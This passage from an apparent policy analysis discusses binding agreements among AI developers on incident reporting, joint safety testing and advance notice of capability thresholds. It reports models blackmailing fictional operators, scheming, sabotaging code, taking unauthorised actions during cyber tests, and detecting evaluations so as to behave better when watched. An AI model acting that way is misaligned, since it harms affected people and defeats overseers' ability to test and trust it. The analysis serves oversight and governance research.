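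Most sharing through these centres is voluntary, and voluntary exchanges can shrink quickly. In 2024 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that the government's automated exchange of cyber-threat clues had shrunk from 304 participating organisations in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of clues exchanged had fallen by 93%, partly because a federal agency that contributed heavily had stopped. The exchange had no rule that could keep a large contributor in, though competition did not cause the decline.

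### Deadlines already in law

Developers already face legal deadlines for reporting some incidents to governments.

| Rule | Events covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents, with a definition close to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
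| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

The EU Act itself requires reports "without undue delay". The specific deadlines come from a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it in 2025. The code also asks for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is open and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

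Only the European rules come close to covering the break-ins of 2026. If the five-day limit applied, Anthropic would have had until 29 July to report the incidents it found on 24 July, and Google until early August. But the EU rules concern models on the European market, so they may not cover the Hugging Face break-in, where an unreleased research model did most of the damage. That break-in didn't meet California's definition either, and the others probably wouldn't have.

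New York's 72-hour deadline would suit a contract because a developer could use much of the same report to comply with both the law and the contract. Its starting point is less suitable, because the period starts only when the developer "determines" that an incident occurred. A developer could take three weeks to do that without using any of its 72 hours, which is the weakness that OpenAI's case exposed.

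### Verifiability, competitive cost and precedent

Compliance with the duty to report incidents is fairly easy to verify. Once an event is known, an arbitrator can compare the date of the notice with the developer's internal records and the victim's logs. It is still difficult to prove that a developer had an incident it did not report. The duty to search after a rival's notice partly solves this problem, because a developer that does not report the result of its search is visibly in breach.

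An arbitrator could verify that a developer sent its quarterly accounts of near misses and that they matched its recorded repairs. The contract shouldn't require a developer to report every near miss, because nobody could verify that it had.

Reporting incidents puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage mostly through legal risk, since a confidential notice harms its reputation less than a newspaper story. Searching for incidents also takes staff time, and a developer may have to interrupt its tests, as Anthropic did. Near misses carry less legal risk because nobody was harmed, but reporting them can reveal more about unreleased models and training methods. A developer that looks harder for near misses will also have more to report, so if members treated a high count as a sign of carelessness, they would discourage the searching they need.

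Experts seem to think sharing incidents is worth the burden. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research to rank ways of making AI more secure. Sharing information and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests to developers, but the paper doesn't list sharing incidents among the recommendations that match Irregular's business.

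Precedent is strong for reporting incidents to an authority and weaker for reporting them to competitors. None of the examples here requires a company to tell its rivals about its own failures within three days. Aviation has half a century of experience with near-miss reporting, but the American system relies on a regulator's power to waive penalties. The Cyber Threat Alliance shows that rivals will agree to share a minimum amount of information, though so far only about other people's wrongdoing.

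## A duty to test each other's models under a joint protocol

A developer can report only the faults that somebody has found. Its own staff tend to look in familiar places, so a rival's staff may find faults they miss. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025, in what they called a pilot. Each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results on 27 August.

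A binding duty would need much more detail than a pilot, starting with what exactly each developer would be promising.

### Access, testing and action

"Joint testing" can refer to any of three promises, and some are much easier to prove than others.

A developer can promise to let a rival's testers use a named model for a set period, with certain safeguards switched off. Account records show whether the testers had that access. If their login stopped working on the fourth day, either company can use the records to prove it to an arbitrator.

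A developer can also promise to run an agreed set of tests on its own models. It would log every run and keep a digital fingerprint of the model's files that would reveal any later change. An auditor could repeat a sample of the tests, comparing failure rates rather than exact wording because models rarely give the same answer twice.

It is hardest to prove whether a developer has kept a promise to act on the results. Suppose a rival finds that a model gives useful help with making a poison in 8% of attempts, and the developer retrains it until the rate is 3%. One expert would say the developer had kept its promise, and another would say the model should not be on sale. The arbitrator would then have to decide how safe the model must be, which is the question a process duty is meant to avoid.

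It is also hard to prove that a test result caused a change. Anthropic's tests found that some OpenAI models were too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI replied that GPT-5, launched earlier in August, was much better in this respect, and that the findings broadly matched work it was already doing. That may well be true, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic's tests made any difference.

A contract can partly avoid this problem by requiring the company to decide how to respond to a finding, rather than requiring it to fix the fault. Within ten working days of receiving a finding, a named senior officer would sign a reply saying whether the company will fix the fault, disputes it, or accepts the risk, and why. If the company chose to fix it, the tester could repeat the test within 60 days. The company could still accept a risk that alarmed its rivals, but a named officer would be on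 record as having accepted it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that sit outside the model, because these would have interfered with the tests.

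OpenAI looked at four kinds of behaviour:

- **Following the operator's instructions when a user pushes against them.** Both Claude models and o3 got a perfect score at keeping a secret password.
- **Resisting jailbreaks.** o3 and o4-mini did better than Claude.
- **Making up facts.** The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers.
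- **Scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge.** o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned at length before answering than when it didn't.

Anthropic focused on simulations in which a model could flatter a user, help with a crime, sabotage a task or protect itself from being shut down. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini caused more concern than comparable Claude models, especially by helping with harmful requests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) gives detailed instructions for making drugs as an example of this help. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator, but no model appeared to be seriously misaligned.

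The jailbreak test is the most useful part for anyone drafting a contract. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 disguised forms and used a program to grade the answers. Claude scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the apparent failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the difference came from the grader, which often marked a polite refusal as a failure. If a contract had attached a penalty to the score, Anthropic might have been penalized for the grader's errors. OpenAI checked the grading and reported the problem, but a less scrupulous rival might not have checked.

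Some tests also favoured one side. In one test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed to Claude difficult conversations that people had found by attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude did better than o3, but no one had tailored the conversations to Claude. OpenAI warned that exact comparisons between the companies would be unfair.

The exercise covered only models already on sale, and GPT-5 was released too late to be included. It did not estimate how likely any of this behaviour was in ordinary use. Because some external safeguards were relaxed, the results describe the models more than the products customers used.

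### Testing beyond the two companies

A company often doesn't need a contract to test a rival's model, since it can buy access like any customer. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed a user in experiments. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and elsewhere, describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A contract would add relaxed safeguards, earlier access and an assurance that access will still be available next year.

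That assurance matters even to governments. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. It has tested models before release, including Claude Opus 4.5, but it depends on the companies' goodwill for access.

Wider membership would also mean agreeing on methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) reports that developers assess dangerous abilities in different ways, depending on their resources and how they expect people to use the model. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that standardised joint tests would help developers find faults that their own staff miss, but that fear of competition law may deter them. The World Internet Conference report, whose contributors include people from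 Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, also calls for coordinated tests with comparable results, so there is some Chinese interest in the idea.

Governments have begun to write common guidance on testing models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes NAAIMES, a network of ten members that include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The network's first guidance document (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, and it leaves many of the special problems of testing agents to other documents. Rival developers would need both kinds of test, so they would have to borrow or write much of the protocol themselves.

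UK AISI may be able to help with a joint protocol. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), it promised to work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards, though it is not trying to impose requirements. Its main worry is that risks now appear earlier, during development, and that existing practices haven't kept up. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, likewise describes the guidance as addressing gaps during training and testing. A joint protocol that covered only finished products would miss these earlier risks.

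Developers could make a voluntary practice binding by citing it in their contract. They should cite a specific version, because otherwise an outside body could change the developers' legal duties by updating a web page.

### What a protocol has to settle

Testing could happen in two stages. Before release, a neutral auditor would run tests written by rivals, so no competitor would handle an unreleased model. After release, a rival would test the model directly.

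| Term | Draft rule | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version about to go on sale, and any more capable one that staff use for real work, with all settings and standing instructions | Fingerprint of the files, held by the auditor |
| Level of access | API access for rivals, with outer safeguards both on and off; the auditor also sees raw reasoning and inner layers | Account records |
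| Test set | Members publish half the tests to each other; rivals write the rest and seal them with the auditor | Dated deposits |
| Computing budget | At least 3,000 runs for each serious danger, free to the tester | Usage logs |
| Time window | 15 working days for the auditor before release; 15 for a rival, starting within a month after release | Account records |
| Right of reply | The developer sees every transcript from its model and has ten working days to answer; its answer stays attached to the report | Dated letters |
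| Publication | Members get the full report after the reply; the public gets a summary after 90 days | Dated copies |
| Confidentiality | Named testers only, who do no model development for six months | Signed list and staff records |
| Containment | No live internet, monitoring during every run, and a right for either company to stop the test | Network and monitoring logs |

The computing budget matters because a small test can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs on average, a tester has a 63% chance of seeing it in 1,000 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000. A developer that granted full access but only 50 runs would technically keep its promise, but the tester would have only about a 5% chance of seeing the behaviour.

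A very small test can miss even common behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of UK AISI's 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing no such action. There is some precedent for giving testers their budget for free. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its assessments, but that companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

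Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it might do if an attacker got past the filters. Reporting only those results would make a well-protected product look worse than it is, so the tester also runs the model with the safeguards on to see what a customer is likely to encounter.

Containment needs its own clause because a test can itself cause harm, as happened in the break-ins of 2026. After the incident in its own tests, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A contract should make whoever runs the test environment responsible for sealing it. Otherwise, if Claude escaped from a test at OpenAI, Anthropic and OpenAI could each blame the other.

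### When everyone keeps the protocol and the result still misleads

Suppose a rival completes all 3,000 runs on the right model, in the right period, and finds nothing. Nobody has broken the contract, even if a month later, in a customer's office, the model shows the behavior the test was meant to detect.

One possible reason is that the model recognised the test. An alignment test checks whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, so the result is unreliable if the model suspects it is being watched and behaves better than it otherwise would. This is less of a problem for tests of ability, because a model usually has little reason to hide what it can do.

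Models now often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's account of the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some of the weakening came faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

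The 96% figure is easy to over-read, because a model can wonder whether it is in a test and then decide that it isn't, or decide that it is and behave the same anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's narrower measure, in which investigators look inside the model for signs that it treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how the choices changed, or even whether they changed for the better.

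A small experiment with a related model suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that tempted it to cheat. When a sentence at the start stated that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The author calls the work tentative. It covers one task and one added sentence, chosen because it had been the most telling change in earlier work.

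Still, the numbers show what could go wrong with a pass mark. Suppose a protocol allows a cheating rate of up to 10%, and a model cheats 7% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 34% of the time otherwise. If it spots the test in 96% of runs, the tester will measure a rate of about 8%. The model passes, and then cheats in a third of its real tasks. (This combines figures from different models and different tests, so it is only an illustration.)

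A protocol could include two versions of each test, one openly labelled as a test and one as realistic as possible. A large difference in the model's behaviour between the two would be a warning, but a small one is harder to interpret, since the model may behave the same everywhere or may have recognised both as tests.

Volkswagen's diesel cars posed a cruder version of this problem. Their software recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test lasted. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The nearest equivalent for AI is to check how models behave during real work. OpenAI already monitors its models during internal use, so an auditor could take a random sample of the monitoring records and compare the rate of misbehaviour with the rate in the tests, and rivals wouldn't need to see the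 records.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests, but a model may learn to detect tests without anyone at the developer intending it. A penalty would therefore be unfair unless the developer had trained the model to detect them.

Bad results deserve more weight than good ones. After the UK AISI break-ins, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its human targets were simulated, but gave poor reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it had said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. The protocol should adopt that rule so that a developer could not dismiss a failure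 by arguing that its model knew the targets were simulated.

Test awareness also makes good results harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in similar tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they are better at recognising tests. An arbitrator can't resolve that question if two expert organisations can't.

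A developer could also mislead a tester by submitting a different version from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, where it came second. The downloadable version was ranked later and came 32nd. A fingerprint prevents this if the auditor checks it against the files in use after release. It must also cover the settings, because the same model can behave very differently with different standing instructions.

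Training towards known tests is harder to catch, since developers are supposed to fix the faults that tests reveal. The sealed half of the test set helps to detect it. If a model fails 1% of the published questions but 15% of sealed ones of the same kind, it has probably learned the answers without losing the fault. But the developer sees the transcripts when it uses its right of reply, so each sealed test works only once and rivals would have to keep writing new ones.

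If the tester finds no fault, its report should state that it found none under the listed conditions, and should never certify that the model is safe. The contract should bar members from using a clean report in advertising. Submitting the wrong version of a model for testing would be a breach that deserves a serious penalty, since it is provable and deliberate.

### What testing costs in competition

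A developer can lose customers when a weakness in its model is published. VentureBeat presented the 2025 exercise as helping businesses choose between models, though OpenAI had warned against exact comparisons. Rivals might therefore be tempted to choose tests on which their own models do well. A 90-day delay before publication would help by giving the developer time to fix a serious fault before attackers and rivals' salespeople learned of it.

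Testers could also copy what they see. Around the time of the 2025 exercise, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. Safety testing and copying are hard to tell apart from outside because both consist of sending a model many questions and studying the answers.

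Limiting the number of runs gives only partial protection. A Stanford-led team showed in early 2025 that training a model on 1,000 worked examples, with reasoning written by a Google model, could make it much better at mathematics. A few thousand transcripts could therefore be valuable if they included the model's full reasoning, so the draft protocol shows that reasoning only to the auditor.

The tester also reveals its own tests. Some of Anthropic's tests covered unusual areas, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and OpenAI said it found them valuable. Copying these tests is welcome, because a good safety test is more useful if every developer has it. A company that had spent a year building a test might object to others copying it, so the contract could credit members for the tests they contribute.

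Delay could be the largest cost. Suppose a new model brings in an extra $10 million a day. Waiting 15 working days, or three weeks, for the auditor would cost $210 million. If the auditor works during the developer's own final tests and adds only three days, the delay would cost $30 million. The auditor should therefore start early. The developer should also be free to release the model once the testing period ends, even if the auditor hasn't finished, because otherwise the auditor or other members would have a veto over new products.

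### Peer review in nuclear power

Nuclear power has the most thorough system of peer review in any dangerous industry. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misunderstood what was happening, and about half the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but the lesson hadn't reached the operators in Pennsylvania. By the end of 1979, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined.

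Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes INPO staff and people who work at other companies' plants. They watch operators at work and in a simulator, follow maintenance crews, interview staff and read records. They then present their findings to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive. The plant responds with a plan for each weakness, and the next team checks the results.

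INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and shares the ratings with the other companies' leaders but not with the public. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes a private annual meeting at which INPO showed the chief executives how every plant had done, so an executive with a poor rating had to sit among peers who knew about it.

The secrecy has legal support. INPO gave some of its reports to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a campaign group sued to see them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could keep them confidential, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. AI developers that shared test reports with a government would want similar protection.

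INPO's ratings also affect what companies pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own together, covers damage to plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Poor performance therefore costs a company money without INPO having to fine it, and a company that left INPO would lose this insurance.

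Peer pressure has not always been enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The regulator shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owners a scathing letter, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Without the shutdown, the company might have kept ignoring INPO's criticism.

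The visits can also miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. The damage had been growing for years, while both INPO and the regulator inspected the plant several times.

American nuclear plants produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO probably contributed to this improvement, but the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and owners had strong financial reasons to keep their plants running.

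The comparison with AI is weakest on competition. When INPO began, most of its members were local monopolies, so a company in Georgia lost no customers by showing one in Illinois how to maintain its pumps. Some nuclear companies now compete in electricity markets, but a visiting engineer still can't take away a design that will win over the host's customers. OpenAI's testers might learn design details from Anthropic that help OpenAI win Anthropic's customers.

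INPO's members also need a licence from the regulator to operate, and they share an insurer, whereas frontier developers have neither arrangement. Nuclear plants change slowly enough for a visit every two years, but a developer may release several new models in that time. Plant operators know when a team is watching them, a problem similar to one in model testing, and INPO's teams partly make up for this by reading records from the months when no team was there.

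Peer review among accounting firms is a closer but less encouraging precedent. From the late 1970s, large American accounting firms reviewed each other's work every three years, although they competed for the same clients. Critics complained that none of the biggest firms ever failed a review. In January 2002, Arthur Andersen announced that Deloitte had given it a clean report. Enron, whose accounts Andersen had audited, had gone bankrupt a month earlier. Later that year, Congress set up a public board to inspect the firms instead.

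Two developers that test each other's models have good reason to be lenient. Developers could reduce this risk by choosing testers at random and never letting two developers test each other in the same round. The auditor could also repeat a sample of each developer's tests to catch any tester that made little effort.

### A verdict on joint testing

Access and testing are easier to verify than incident reporting, because they are due on known dates and a missing test is obvious. An arbitrator could enforce both, along with the duty to sign a reply. An arbitrator couldn't enforce a promise to make the model safer, and shouldn't treat a clean result as proof of how the model behaves outside the test conditions. This caution about clean results will matter more as models get better at recognising tests.

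Joint testing puts developers at a greater competitive disadvantage than incident reporting does, mainly because of delay and the risk of copying. The disadvantage is tolerable for models already on sale, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed when they tested each other's models. For unreleased models, it is probably tolerable only if a neutral auditor handles them.

INPO is a strong precedent for peer review, but it worked among companies that rarely competed and were overseen by a powerful regulator. Accounting firms compete directly, as AI developers do, and their experience with peer review is a reason to keep the auditor in charge of the most important tests.

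## A duty to give notice before crossing a capability threshold

Under a duty to give notice, a developer would promise to warn a named recipient at least 60 days before one of its models crosses an agreed capability threshold. This would help others prepare earlier than an audit would, because an auditor can test a model only once it exists, and by then the developer's staff may already be working with it. In the notice, the developer would state which threshold the model is approaching, roughly when it expects the model to cross, and which safeguards will be in place by then. An escalation procedure should set out what the recipient must do next.

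A developer can easily prove when it sent a notice, but proving when the notice was due is much harder because the due date depends on a forecast of when the model would cross the threshold.

### Forecasting the date

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses item response theory, a method examiners also use to compare students who took different exams. The method puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. A model does well on benchmarks below its level and badly on those above it, so it can get a score without taking every test.

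In November 2026 the best public score was 174, and it had been rising by about 14 points a year. If a contract set its threshold at 180, the best score would reach it in about five months at that rate. An error of three points in the score would shift that estimate by about two and a half months in either direction.

Suppose, for illustration, that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points, equal to 78 days of progress. A developer that sends its notice 60 days before the expected crossing date will give less than 60 days' warning half the time. To be 84% sure of giving the full 60 days, it must send the notice 138 days before the expected date, and to be 98% sure, 216 days before. The expected date is only 156 days away, so the developer would have needed to send notice two months ago to be 98% sure.

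Scores also rise in jumps. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 133 and the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 140, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of figures that Anthropic published. A seven-point jump from 174 would pass 180.

Public scores also leave out models a developer has not released. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, Brinton used a METR chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models between late February and late September 2026, and found the internal models ahead by about five points on average. If the best public model scores 174 and the best internal one scores 179, the developer is less than four weeks from crossing the threshold.

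A contract can't treat every late notice as a breach, because an honest forecast may be wrong by months. But if the contract excuses honest errors, a dishonest developer will claim to have made one.

One solution is to put the forecast into the contract as a formula. The formula could estimate the time left before the threshold from the developer's latest score from an outside tester and the average yearly rise in the best score, and the contract would require notice whenever that estimate is under six months. On the November figures, the developer whose model scored 174 would owe notice immediately. The formula would sometimes be wrong, but an arbitrator could repeat the calculation in minutes, and the developer would be in breach only if it ignored the result. The outside tester would need access to internal models, or the formula would start from the wrong score.

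### Events that could trigger notice

A contract could avoid forecasts altogether by tying the notice to an event with a date.

| Trigger | Warning it gives | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a training run above a set size | Months before the model is finished | Computing records | Smaller runs can produce leading models |
| Score on an agreed test | None, unless a lower score triggers an early warning | Test logs | The developer may delay the test |
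| First internal use | As long as the contract requires | Fingerprint of the model's files, access logs | "Use" needs a careful definition |
| Release | None for risks inside the company | Public | The model may have been in use for months |

**Training runs** are attractive as a trigger for notice because developers plan and budget for them. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators liked this trigger because pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, needed so much computing power and energy that outsiders could track who was scaling it up. Scaling laws, which are known relationships between the size of a run and its results, also gave a rough idea of how capable the model would be.

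Training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's capability. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) covers a disclosure by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ as its compute threshold for frontier models. A contract with the same threshold could have missed most of the year's Claude models. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also catch many models that nobody is worried about, and it would have to be lowered repeatedly as training became more efficient.

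**Test scores** are closer to what people fear. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. A contract could require notice if the model raised novices' success rate from, say, 10% to 20%. By then the model would already have the ability, so the contract would also need a warning score, perhaps 15%. It would need a timetable for testing too, because delaying the test would delay the notice.

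Such a trigger depends on an accurate test. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, warned that tests were not on track to support commitments tied to capability thresholds. The companies' own thresholds are often too vague to help. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies they graded scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. An arbitrator who had to decide what "severe" meant would again have to judge safety, not only whether a company gave notice.

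**First internal use** is the best of the four triggers, because serious risks can start then. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples of what a misaligned model could do long before its release: secretly start running copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo Research, which tests models for such behaviour, adds that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in.

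*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) drafts a workable rule. A developer would file a fingerprint of a new model's files with an auditor, and staff could then use the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. The auditor could release one named model early to deal with a specific emergency. The rule would cover only models that are substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. This exempts minor updates, but somebody has to decide what "substantially" means.

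annawang has legislation in mind, but developers could write the same rule into a contract. Use should begin when anyone first gives the model work other than testing it. METR's chart dated Anthropic's internal models from when most employees could use them. That is a sensible way to draw a chart, but under a contract with the same definition, almost half the staff could use a model before notice was due.

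A ten-day wait is tolerable because staff can keep using the previous model. A 90-day wait would be much more disruptive. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's figures include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. With 90-day waits, staff might not have been able to use the August model until the November one appeared.

**Release** is too late a trigger for the same reason. Those three models were still unreleased in early December, so a duty triggered by release would not have produced notice of any of them by then. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own research would never owe notice of it, even though that model might be helping to build the next one.

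### The argument over perplexity

A capability threshold also requires a way to measure capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, which they call the loss.

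Pachocki published OpenAI's figures from GPT-3.5 onwards and proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) quotes the two principles in OpenAI's piece, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

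Perplexity has an advantage as the threshold measure for a duty of notice because developers can predict it. Scaling laws let them estimate a model's loss, and therefore its perplexity, before training begins, so a developer could know months ahead that its next model would cross the threshold.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

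The main one is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for solving problems. oaoage gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If a contract had required notice at a loss of 0.89, OpenAI would have had to give notice for GPT-4.5 but not for o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

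Kaplan also objects that a developer could change its loss by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice that trick, so they worry more about subtle ones and want auditors to read the training code and data. They still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance.

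Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. This objection is stronger against a limit than against a duty of notice, because a developer might redesign its whole training programme to avoid having to stop, but would be unlikely to do so just to avoid giving notice. Larsen and colleagues also fear that under a limit, developers would store up better training methods and then use them all at once when the limit was lifted. A duty of notice wouldn't cause this, because it doesn't stop developers from using new methods as they find them.

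Developers also can't compare their models' losses directly, since each uses its own code and data to measure them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, suggests that the trend within one company's models matters most at first. A duty of notice could use that trend, requiring a developer to give notice whenever it expects its next model's loss to be at least, say, 3% below that of the last model it gave notice of.

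oaoage reports that Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including general ability, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two matter most to safety and are probably the hardest to measure. For notice, a simple combination would do. If notice were due when a model crossed either a loss threshold or a test-score threshold, GPT-4.5 would have triggered it through its loss and o3 through its score.

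The exchange is also some evidence that disclosure can spread without a contract. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. That fits the stag hunt, in which each company will cooperate if it expects the others to do the same. But each company chose what to publish and when, and one that had fallen behind might have published nothing.

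### Why notice might make things worse

If a developer tells its rivals that it is two months from a major advance, they may cut their safety work to catch up. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known version of this argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

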